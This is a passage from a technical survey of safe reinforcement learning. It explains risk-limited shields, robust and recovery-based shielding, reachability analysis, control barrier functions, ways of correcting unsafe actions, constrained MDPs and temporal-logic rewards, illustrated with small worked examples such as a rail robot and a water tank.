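Neither kind of threshold limits the risk of a whole run. Suppose an action has a safety value of 0.99 and, if nothing goes wrong, leads back to a state from which the agent could stay safe for certain. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows the action every time. An agent that takes it 100 times stays safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The safety value does not account for these repeated risks because it assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action.

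Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in an extended version of MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, it slipped north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tile's tilt. They also trained an agent without a shield, and averaged five runs for each setting. The threshold determined how far from the lava the shield kept the agent. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and violated the rule only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

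One should expect a few violations with such thresholds. If every episode contains a single action with a 0.001 risk of a fall, 10,000 episodes will contain about ten falls.

### A limit on the total risk

A more natural requirement is that the probability of violating the specification over the whole run is at most ν. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can enforce this limit without also blocking some policies that meet it.

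Their five-state example can be pictured as a building where a fair coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to a crash, and the total probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the crash exit in only one room, whichever it is, crashes with probability exactly 0.5, so it respects the limit. A policy that takes the crash exit in both rooms always crashes.

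Suppose the robot is in room 1 and heads for the crash exit. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done in room 2, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with a policy that respects the limit. If it allows the move and the corresponding one in room 2, it also allows the policy that always crashes. With a limit of zero there is no conflict, because any action that could lead to a crash breaks the limit by itself. That is why the shield from the safety game could be both correct and minimally interfering.

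Heck and colleagues propose several ways to deal with this result. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible wherever the shield does not observe it. It adds up the extra risk of each choice along the run so far, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the allowance. In the building, the crash exit adds 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 in either room, so the shield allows it in both. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it does not observe. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the building it blocks the crash exit in both rooms.

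A better shield for the building allows the crash exit in room 1 and blocks it in room 2. This shield stays within the limit, but allowing any additional policy would exceed it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. Most environments have many saturated shields, and the limit alone is no basis for choosing between them. The general proof that saturated shields exist does not show how to find one.

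Heck and colleagues can approach a saturated shield step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of choices that the agent wanted to make. For each choice, they calculate the highest total risk that any agent could run if the shield also allowed that choice, and they add it only if the risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a choice added early can use up the risk allowance that a more useful one would have needed.

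The same procedure works during operation, but the shield must change only between runs. In the building, a shield that updated itself during a run would calculate in room 1 that allowing the crash exit gives a crash risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, and allow it. If the coin had landed the other way, the shield would have allowed the crash exit in room 2 for the same reason. Each version of the shield would respect the limit, but the robot would crash on every run.

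Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four environments of between 15 and about 87,000 states. In one, a power-management task, an agent trained only for reward failed with probability 0.479. With the limit set at 0.01, the shield that permits a fixed extra risk allowed every choice and left the probability at 0.479. The shield built during operation reduced it to 0.010 and allowed 79 per cent of the agent's choices, slightly more than the 77 per cent under a shield that tolerates no risk. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, the zero-risk shield allowed 21 per cent of the choices, the shield built during operation 54 per cent, and one built from a log 66 per cent. When the agent in that task chose at random, the new shields allowed no more than the zero-risk shield, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history.

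The new shields answer at least 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for many uses. However, they need a lot of data, and in most tests they took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to the best result. They also require the exact transition probabilities.

### Spending a risk budget

Another way to limit the total risk is to divide it among the time steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies, one for the task and a backup policy that only tries to avoid violations. At step t, the shield lets the task policy act if the probability of a violation would be below a budget εₜ with the backup policy taking over immediately afterwards. If the budgets add up to at most ε, and the backup policy is good enough in the initial states, the probability of a violation in the whole run is at most ε, whatever the task policy does.

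The budget is hard to divide between steps. An even split over a run of T steps gives each step ε/T. If the total is 0.05 and the run has 100 steps, each step gets 0.0005, so the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.001 even if it is the only risky action in the run. For runs without a fixed end, the budgets can shrink fast enough from step to step that their sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli give a series in which the first step gets about 61 per cent of the total and the tenth about 0.6 per cent, which suits few tasks. In practice they track the remaining budget, subtracting only the risk of an immediate violation at each step and adjusting what is left to account for the agent having avoided a violation so far.

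An earlier method, ProbShield, divides the budget among the possible next states instead. Before the coin toss, the robot's policy would have to split its budget of 0.5 between the rooms, for example by assigning 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which averages 0.5. This avoids the impossibility result, because the shield no longer depends on what the robot would have done in the other room. However, the action space is larger, because the agent must learn to choose budgets as well as actions. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods in four small environments with known probabilities, and theirs earned higher returns in all four. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one environment, by about as much as sampling error would explain.

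### When the probabilities are only estimates

Engineers seldom know the exact transition probabilities. They can estimate them by counting observed transitions, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact loses its guarantee. For example, if a robot has crossed a tile 100 times without slipping, the estimated probability of slipping is zero, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to 3.6 per cent.

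In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build the shield from such intervals. They treat the environment as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses any probabilities within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, a policy that is safe against the adversary is also safe in the real environment.

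All the intervals have to be correct at once. If a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence must be 95 per cent, each interval can have at most a 0.00005 probability of being wrong. After 100 crossings without a slip, the interval for the tile's slip probability extends to about 10 per cent, and after 20,000 crossings to about 0.05 per cent.

The shield assigns budgets to the next states, as ProbShield does. Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.1 and considers an action that leads to state B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to state A. From A the agent can stay safe for certain, while from B the probability of a violation is at least 0.3, so B needs a budget of at least 0.3. In the worst case B has probability 0.2 and uses up 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06 of the agent's budget. That leaves 0.04, so A can have a budget of 0.05, because 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04. A shield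 that used the midpoint of 0.15 would have given A about 0.065. If the true probability of B is 0.2, the total risk could then reach 0.112, above the limit of 0.1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with the stated confidence, every policy the shield permits meets the safety limit in the real environment during and after learning. Under further conditions on the abstraction, the best permitted policy also approaches the best safe policy as the number of samples grows and the intervals shrink.

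Counting observed transitions cannot show that an unobserved one is impossible. The method therefore assumes that the engineers know either which transitions can happen or a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. It also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take from a simulator. Their guarantee covers the agent's exploration once the shield exists, but not the data collection before that, and the simulator must have the same probabilities as the real system.

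The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. At an overall confidence of 0.95, the robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. Shields based on point estimates frequently missed it with small and moderate samples, though they often earned good rewards. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used 15 episodes and three random seeds, which is too few to check a high safety level precisely, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the experiments.

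Goodall and Belardinelli show how much data such guarantees can require if the agent has to gather it itself. One version of their method estimates the probabilities from the agent's own visits. Their theorem requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and ε′ is an error tolerance smaller than the step's risk budget. With H = 20 and ε′ = 0.001, this factor alone is 400 million. The required number is sufficient, and far fewer visits may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee before the agent reaches it.

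### Learning the dynamics with a backup controller

Counting visits doesn't work when the state consists of continuous quantities such as an angle and a speed, because the agent never visits exactly the same state twice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli replace the counts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is small near past observations and large far from them.

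The method also needs a simple backup controller and an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the next state and the states that would follow if the backup controller then ran for N steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The agent may leave the invariant set as long as the shield predicts that the backup controller can bring it back within N steps.

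Each check may fail with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over the run, as in *RECREG*. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 0.90.

This guarantee has more conditions than the one for robust shielding. The system must start inside the invariant set, and disturbances must stay within known bounds. The Gaussian process must be well calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty covers its actual errors. The true distribution of future states must also be close enough to normal for the ellipsoids to be accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli checked this last condition by experiment and found that it broadly held in most test environments.

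In all ten control tasks, which included balancing a pole and steering around obstacles, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training, averaged over five runs. A comparison algorithm that penalises violations without blocking them ended with a safety probability of zero in four of the tasks. Early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, the shielded agent violated its constraints, so the method does not meet Alshiekh and colleagues' definition, which requires safety throughout learning.

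The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed quantities. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing to the robot's behaviour. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small invariant set and say that verifying larger ones for such systems is an open problem. The backup controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so the engineer who prepared it knew the dynamics, although the learning agent did not.

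### Reachability analysis

A safe set is a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe from then on. An invariant set is one kind of safe set. In a continuous system, a safe set plays the role of the winning region in the safety game, and reachability analysis is the main way to compute one.

A car driving towards a wall shows what such a computation has to find. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, then at 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from the wall it has not crashed, but a crash is already inevitable. The set of all such states, together with the crashes themselves, is the backward reachable tube. To find it, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a value function V that they define backwards from the final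 time step K:

```
V(x, K)  =  ℓ(x)
V(x, k)  =  min( ℓ(x),  max over actions u of
                        min over disturbances d of  V(f(x, u, d), k+1) )
```

Here x is the state, f(x, u, d) is the next state, and ℓ(x) is a safety margin that is positive only outside the failure set. For the car, ℓ can be the distance to the wall. V is then the smallest margin in the remaining time if the controller makes the best choices and the disturbances are as bad as possible. This is the backward calculation of the safety game with a margin in place of a yes or no. Over a long enough horizon and without disturbances, the value for a moving car is the distance that remains after full braking:

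```
V  =  distance − speed² / 16
```

At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, V is 5 metres. A shield can let the agent drive freely while V is well above zero and brake fully when V nears zero. *Contract2Reach* (2026) states the general result that a system stays out of the failure set until the end of the horizon if it starts with V above zero and follows the optimal control. A guarantee for all time requires a horizon long enough that extending it further would not change V.

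In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name. The method can handle failure sets of any shape, and an exact solution gives the largest possible safe set, so a shield based on it interferes as little as possible. Most systems have no formula for V like the one for the car, so a computer has to calculate V at every point of a grid.

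### How many variables can reachability analysis handle?

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that, with 101 points per variable, two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸ and six need more than 10¹². Storing one number per point for six variables takes several terabytes. A robot arm usually has two variables per joint, an angle and a speed, so an arm with three joints has six.

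*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit of grid computations at roughly five or six variables, and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes. This limit depends on how coarse a grid engineers accept. With 31 points per variable instead of 101, a six-variable grid needs about 7 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary computer, but it gives a much less precise boundary. Engineers can also split some systems into parts and analyse each separately.

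Neural networks have gone far beyond this limit by approximating V instead of storing it on a grid. Feng and colleagues train theirs backwards in time, one window of time steps after another, with each finished window providing fixed target values for the window that precedes it in time. They penalise the network more heavily for classing an unsafe state as safe than for the opposite error. They applied the method to problems with up to 80 state variables, and their learned safety filter kept a small physical racing car from colliding. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling for a pursuit game between 15 simulated vehicles with 45 state variables in total. A grid with 101 points per variable would need about 10⁹⁰ cells, while the sampling method uses about 7 megabytes per iteration.

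These methods do not extend the grid computation's guarantee to larger systems. In the pursuit game, there is no grid solution to compare the result with. A learned V can be positive in a state from which a crash is inevitable, and a shield that relied on it would let the agent enter that state. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) measures how often such errors matter for a simulated four-rotor drone with ten state variables. Depending on the setting, between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent of test flights collided under its method, compared with between 0.10 and 13.2 per cent under a competing method that trains a separate network for each scene.

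The low collision rate required some caution. The new method recovered 99.5 per cent of a reference safe set when there were few obstacles, but only 79 per cent when there were many. One collision in several hundred or several thousand flights may be acceptable for many purposes, but this rate was measured in particular surroundings and could be different in others. Exact computation can now handle one or two more variables than before, and the much larger figures apply to approximations.

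Set-based reachability analysis avoids the grid by calculating forwards from the current state. It starts with a simple shape that contains every state the system could be in, and at each step it computes a shape that contains every state the system could be in next. The shield accepts the agent's action if all the shapes avoid the unsafe region and the last one ends inside a known safe set. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables for most kinds of shape. The method is cautious because the shapes have to be larger than the sets they enclose. If a corner of one touches the unsafe region, the shield rejects the action even if the system could never reach that corner.

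Krasowski and colleagues used this kind of check for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a bounded random disturbance. They first computed an invariant set, and the shield then only had to test whether all possible next states lay inside it. With each of five learning algorithms, the shielded agents never violated the constraints during training, while the unshielded agents did. The form of the invariant set that made the test simple requires too much computation for larger systems.

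### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the check at run time cheaper still. It is a function h that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The agent may take any action that satisfies

```
dh/dt  ≥  −α(h)
```

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, h may fall only as fast as α(h) allows. Far from the boundary it may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

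Suppose a robot moves along a rail at position s, its action a is its speed, and it must not pass s = 1. Take h = 1 − s and α(h) = h. The rate of change of h is −a, so the condition becomes −a ≥ −(1 − s), or

```
a  ≤  1 − s
```

The robot may move at a speed of at most 1 when s = 0, 0.5 when s = 0.5 and 0.1 when s = 0.9. If it starts at 0 and always moves as fast as the rule permits, it reaches 0.95 after about three seconds and never reaches 1. If a gust of wind can add up to 0.1 to its speed, the rule has to hold for the worst gust and becomes a ≤ 0.9 − s.

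The choice of α determines how cautious the robot is. With α(h) = 5h, the limit is a ≤ 5(1 − s), and the robot gets to 0.95 in about 0.6 seconds. In continuous time it still never reaches the end. But a real controller updates its action at intervals. With two updates a second, a robot that starts at 0 with speed 5 travels 2.5 units before the next update and runs off the rail. With α(h) = h and the same update rate, it covers at most half of the remaining distance between updates, so it stays on the rail.

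In many physical systems, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition on h is then a linear constraint on the action, and at every step a standard optimisation routine can find the permitted action closest to the agent's choice. This requires no grid and no prediction of future states.

The difficulty lies in finding h. For the car, the action is the acceleration, and the distance to the wall no longer works as a barrier function. Its rate of change depends on the current speed, which the agent cannot alter instantly, so the condition does not restrict the action at all. A suitable function has to include the braking distance:

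```
h  =  distance − speed² / 16
```

When this h reaches zero for a moving car, the condition permits only full braking. This h is the same function as V in the reachability analysis, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* lists control barrier functions among the uses of a Hamilton-Jacobi solution. An engineer can write the function down for a car and a wall. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a control barrier function is hard in general, especially with moving obstacles, and that the computation required can again grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

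An h found without solving the full problem often describes only part of the largest safe set, and the agent then has to stay inside that part. Uncertainty about the system shrinks this region further. If the road may be wet and the engineers can rely on only half the braking power, the 16 in the formula becomes 8. The shield then keeps a car travelling at 20 metres per second at least 50 metres from the wall, even on a dry road where 25 metres would be enough.

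## Does the agent learn to be safe, or is it only stopped from being unsafe?

The shield overrode Goodall and Belardinelli's one-legged robot at every step, while other shielded agents need hardly any correction by the end of training. The difference depends on the task, on how the engineers have the shield change an unsafe action, and on what they have the learning algorithm record afterwards.

### Replacement, projection and masking

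Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of changing an action. In the formulas below, Safe(s) is the set of actions the shield can verify as safe in state s, π is the agent's policy, a is the action the agent proposes, and b is the action the environment receives.

```
replacement:  b = a if a is in Safe(s), otherwise b = ψ(s)
projection:   b = the action in Safe(s) that is closest to a
masking:      the agent draws b from Safe(s) with probability
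              π(b | s) / (sum of π(c | s) over all c in Safe(s))
```

In replacement, the function ψ supplies a safe substitute. It can draw one at random from Safe(s) or use a fallback controller, a simple controller verified to be safe. Pranger and Könighofer also mention using the safe action that the agent rates highest. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds and steering angles but may not exist for actions like "open the door" and "pick up the box". Replacement and projection are post-posed, since they correct a choice the agent has already made, while masking is preemptive.

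The robot on the rail shows how each method affects exploration. At position 0.5, its speed must not exceed 0.5. Suppose it can choose from five speeds, and its policy gives the two unsafe ones a total probability of 0.6. The table shows how often the robot then moves at each speed.

| Method | Speed 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
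| Replacement by a random safe speed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement by stopping | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Random replacement spreads the blocked probability evenly over the safe speeds, so the robot explores more and makes less use of what it has learned. With stopping as the fallback, the robot mostly learns what happens when it stands still. Projection moves all the blocked probability to the fastest safe speed, which is at the boundary of the safe set. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues noticed that an action on the boundary often leads to a state with few safe actions, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. Masking keeps the proportions of the original policy, which gave speed 0.5 twice the probability of each slower speed.

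Replacement requires the shield to find only one safe action per state, while masking requires the whole safe set, or at least a large part of it. With a short list of actions, the shield can test them one by one, but with continuous actions it needs a description of the set. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the agent's actions to fit within that set. If accelerations range from −2 to 2 and only those between −1 and 1 are safe, the shield halves every proposal. This also changes proposals that were already safe, and it works only if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range.

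Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step. The constraint can come from a control barrier function or from model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions that brings the system into a set of states where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The shield picks the plan whose first action is closest to the one the agent proposed. If it finds no such plan, the system continues with the previous plan. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors can make the problem unsolvable in practice, so projection often also needs a fallback controller.

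### What the agent learns from a correction

A learning algorithm records each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward. After a correction there are two actions it could record, and Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

```
own action:               (s, a, s′, r)
own action with penalty:  (s, a, s′, r − p)
executed action:          (s, b, s′, r)
both:                     (s, a, s′, r − p) and (s, b, s′, r)
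```

The next state s′ and the reward r always come from the executed action. Suppose the rail robot's reward is its speed, and it proposes speed 1 but moves at 0.5. Under the first option, it records that speed 1 earned 0.5, which is wrong for the rail but correct for the rail and shield together. Under the third option, it records that speed 0.5 earned 0.5, which is correct for the rail but teaches the robot nothing about proposing speed 1.

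Recording only the executed action suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another rule selected. On-policy algorithms assume that the recorded actions come from the agent's current policy, so learning from a substitute action that this policy would almost never choose can harm training. Krasowski and colleagues observed such harm with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and recommend this way of recording only for off-policy algorithms.

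### Why unsafe proposals can persist

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent may never need to learn to avoid unsafe actions if it credits the reward to the action it chose rather than the one the shield substituted. The shield always replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so a policy that chooses unsafe actions can still earn the highest possible reward.

In the rail example, a robot under projection receives 0.5 for proposing 0.75 or 1, exactly as much as for proposing the best safe speed, so it has no reason to change. Under replacement, an unsafe proposal receives the average reward of its substitutes, as Krasowski and colleagues derive. This average is (0 + 0.25 + 0.5)/3, or 0.25, if the substitute is a random safe speed, and zero if the substitute is stopping. The robot therefore gets more reward by proposing 0.5 itself. Replacement can teach an agent to avoid unsafe proposals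 without any penalty if the substitute is worse than what the agent could have done. If the fallback controller is good at the task, the agent loses little by letting it take over.

Projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. The paper shows how this affects algorithms that train a policy network and a critic network. The critic estimates the return of each action, and the algorithm shifts the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. On the rail, a perfect critic gives the same value to every speed from 0.5 to 1, so a policy that proposes 0.8 has no slope to follow and stays where it is. When an action has several components, the slope disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. Real critics are imperfect, and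 the paper notes that their errors may help by leaving some slope.

A penalty restores the slope. A common choice grows with the size of the correction:

```
p = w · |a − b|²
```

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.0625 for proposing speed 0.75 and 0.25 for proposing speed 1, so the robot has an incentive to slow down. A constant penalty also makes every unsafe proposal worse than the best safe one, but it is the same however far the proposal is from being safe. According to Markgraf and colleagues, penalties proportional to the correction have often worked better than constant penalties or none, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) confirmed this with a physical quadrotor.

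The agent receives these penalties for proposing an action that the shield blocks, not for actually overflowing the tank or hitting a wall, so it can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it. Alshiekh and colleagues still advise keeping the shield on after training, because nothing guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions.

Another remedy is to make the projection the last layer of the policy network, so that the learning algorithm can account for it directly. This alone does not solve the problem, because changing a proposal from 0.80 to 0.81 still has no effect on the executed speed. The learning signal for that change is therefore exactly zero, however imperfect the critic. Markgraf and colleagues tested this approach with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and several training runs failed to converge. With an added term that penalises the correction, it performed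 as well as or better than the usual approach, in which the projection is part of the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. They also prove that the two approaches give identical results for a common class of on-policy algorithms.

Whether the agent's remaining dependence on the shield matters depends on what happens after training. Some researchers aim to phase the shield out. *Safety Filtering While Training* instead judges the agent by its performance with the shield on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this choice by proving that an agent trained behind a shield can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraint. However, an agent that routinely proposes unsafe actions will start carrying them out if the shield stops correcting it. The tank's shield, for example, stops blocking anything if the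 environment behaves in a way the abstraction doesn't cover. An agent that had learned to propose only safe actions might still behave sensibly then.

### What happened in the benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point. The pendulum has two state variables, and the quadrotor, described earlier, has six. They used three off-policy algorithms (TD3, SAC and DQN) and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

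Only the unshielded agents violated the constraints, and they kept doing so after their rewards levelled off. Averaged over the five algorithms, agents using random replacement earned more reward on the quadrotor than those using projection or masking, and the shield intervened less often. Adding a penalty improved both replacement and projection, and the shielded agents then earned more on average than the unshielded ones.

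The averages hide large differences between algorithms. The next table shows how often the shield changed the action in 30 test episodes after training on the quadrotor, for four of the five algorithms. The agents learned from their own actions, with or without a penalty.

| Algorithm | Projection | Projection, penalty | Random replacement | Random replacement, penalty | Fallback | Fallback, penalty |
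|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 47% | 44% | 23% | 10% | 27% | 8% |
| PPO, discrete | 46% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| TD3 | 26% | 26% | 12% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| SAC | 52% | 49% | 5% | 5% | 17% | 4% |

Discrete PPO learned to propose almost only safe actions once it received a penalty. SAC with projection did not, and the shield still corrected about half of its actions. For TD3, the penalty made almost no difference. Random replacement needed fewer corrections than projection for all four algorithms. This fits the rail example, where only projection makes an unsafe proposal as rewarding as the best safe one. The 41 per cent correction rate for discrete PPO with a fallback also fits that example. The fallback controller keeps the quadrotor near its target, which the task rewards, so the agent probably had little to gain by taking over. The shield changed the most actions,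 86 per cent, when continuous PPO with random replacement recorded only the executed action.

In the same tests, the unshielded agents trained with continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent. The unshielded discrete PPO agent had no violations and earned as much reward as the best shielded version. An agent can therefore learn safe behaviour on this task without a shield, although nobody could have relied on that in advance.

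### How general is the advice?

Based on these results, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because it is easy to implement and effective. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable barrier function or predictive controller, and they recommend a penalty where possible. In 2025, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* cited the benchmark as evidence that, in general, replacement performs best.

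Two small tasks are a weak basis for that ranking, especially since they are similar. Both reward the agent for staying close to a resting point well inside the safe set, so safe behaviour also earns high reward. Safety and reward can conflict for a delivery robot that saves time by passing close to obstacles. The ranking also depended on the algorithm. For TD3 on the quadrotor, masking earned the highest reward of the shielded methods, while for continuous PPO it earned one of the lowest.

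Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often represent a complex system by a simple model with an added disturbance. This is a good argument about verification, since the shield only needs the simple model, but it is less convincing about learning, because the agent still has to cope with the full system. They call for comparisons on more complex tasks and consider it unclear how much the choice of substitute action matters.

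Other comparisons do not settle the ranking. In the survey part of their paper, Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a fallback controller did better than random replacement, and one of adaptive cruise control in which an agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Markgraf and colleagues examined only projection, on four tasks that included steering around obstacles and controlling a building's heating.

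Their results qualify the advice about penalties. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm, a penalty clearly improved the pendulum and quadrotor results and slightly improved the heating results. But it slightly reduced performance in the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the unsafe region. An agent that explores near the boundary is penalized repeatedly, so it probably learns to stay too far away. On the pendulum, a large w could also reduce performance considerably.

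Replacement is still a sensible first choice because it needs only one verified action per state, and a small penalty is easy to test. But the evidence does not show that it is the best method when safety and performance conflict.

### Limiting the expected cost

All three methods need a way to verify actions before the agent takes them, and therefore a model of the environment. Constrained Markov decision processes, or constrained MDPs, do without one. Besides the reward rₜ, the agent receives a cost cₜ at each step, for example 1 when the tank overflows and 0 otherwise. It then has to solve the problem

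```
maximise    E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]
subject to  E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ]  ≤  d
```

where E is the expected value over all runs of the policy and d is the permitted cost. If γ is 1 and each run ends with the first overflow, the expected cost is simply the probability of an overflow. With d = 0.01, the tank may overflow in one run out of 100.

If the runs continue and every second of overflow counts as 1 toward the limit d, the constraint instead limits the average overflow time per run. With d = 1, a policy that causes one second of overflow in every run and a policy that causes 100 seconds in one run out of 100 and none in the others both satisfy the constraint.

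A common way to solve the problem is to have the agent maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm raises λ when the measured average cost is above the permitted level, d, and lowers it when the cost is below d. Engineers then choose d instead of guessing the size of a penalty.

The agent measures how often a policy overflows the tank by letting it overflow. Suppose a risky policy overflows the tank in half of all runs but earns 1 unit more per run than a safe policy. The agent will favor the risky policy until λ, the penalty per overflow, reaches 2. If λ starts at zero and, after every 100 runs, the algorithm adds 0.1 times the amount by which the overflow rate exceeds the limit d = 0.01, each update adds 0.1 · (0.5 − 0.01), or 0.049. λ takes 41 updates to pass 2, and the tank overflows about 2,050 times in those runs. A faster update would reduce this number, but the algorithm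 would still have to observe overflows before reacting to them.

Könighofer and colleagues note that constrained MDPs give no safety guarantee during learning. The constraint applies only to the policy the agent should end up with, so the policies it tries along the way can violate it. Even after training, the agent usually has only an approximate solution based on estimated costs.

Users accept this because the method works where nobody can build a shield. It doesn't need an explicit model of the environment or the agent's dynamics, only a signal when something has gone wrong, which a runtime monitor can supply. Krasowski and colleagues see great potential for such methods where unsafe actions cause no major damage. Two thousand overflows in a simulator use only computing time, but would be unacceptable in a real cellar.

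Könighofer and colleagues describe an intermediate solution by Simão and others, in which the agent receives a model of only the safety-related part of the environment. The agent uses this model to restrict its exploration, and can learn an optimal policy for the constrained problem without violating the constraints during learning. As with a shield, the engineers would not have to model the tank's heater.

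### Rewards from temporal logic

A hand-written cost or reward function may omit a detail that matters for safety, and the agent may then collect reward through unsafe behaviour. Some researchers therefore write the safety requirement in temporal logic and derive the reward from the formula automatically.

One method uses a robustness measure, a number for how far a trace is from violating the formula. For the rule that the tank must never run empty or fill up, robustness is the smallest distance to either limit at any time in the run. The engineer's fixed controller keeps the level between 19 and 82 litres, so its robustness is at least 18. A run in which the level drops to 2 litres has a robustness of at most 2. From this difference, the agent learns that the second run came closer to failure, although both satisfied the rule.

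The valve rule has no such natural distance, so researchers can instead translate the formula into an automaton, as for a shield, and attach rewards to its states or transitions. The agent could receive a penalty whenever the automaton enters its error state. For a task such as "fetch the parcel, then deliver it", the automaton can trigger a reward after each stage. The agent has to observe the automaton's state along with the environment's, because the right action can depend on whether the parcel is already on board.

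Könighofer and colleagues explain that agents trained with such rewards try to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, and researchers have proved that some algorithms converge to a policy that achieves this maximum. That maximum may still be low, and the agent can violate the formula many times before it converges. To prevent violations during training, engineers have to restrict exploration as well. Even when the reward is correct, trained agents struggle with states unlike those in their training, according to evidence cited by Krasowski and colleagues.

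Unlike a shield, a reward still gives the agent a goal when perfect safety is impossible. No shield exists for the 5-litre tank, but an agent rewarded for satisfying the specification over a day could learn the policy that fails least often.

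## How does a monitor judge a running system from its trace?

A runtime monitor only observes the system, unlike a shield or a reward. Its task is difficult because it has to judge a run that is still in progress against a specification that describes whole runs, which may go on indefinitely.

### Three verdicts

Suppose the level in the tank must always stay below 100 litres, and the readings so far are 94, 96 and 98. If the monitor reported that the controller had met this rule, it might have to withdraw that verdict a second later. Reporting a violation would also be wrong, because the level may never reach 100. The monitor therefore needs a third verdict for cases where the trace so far doesn't settle whether the rule is met or violated.

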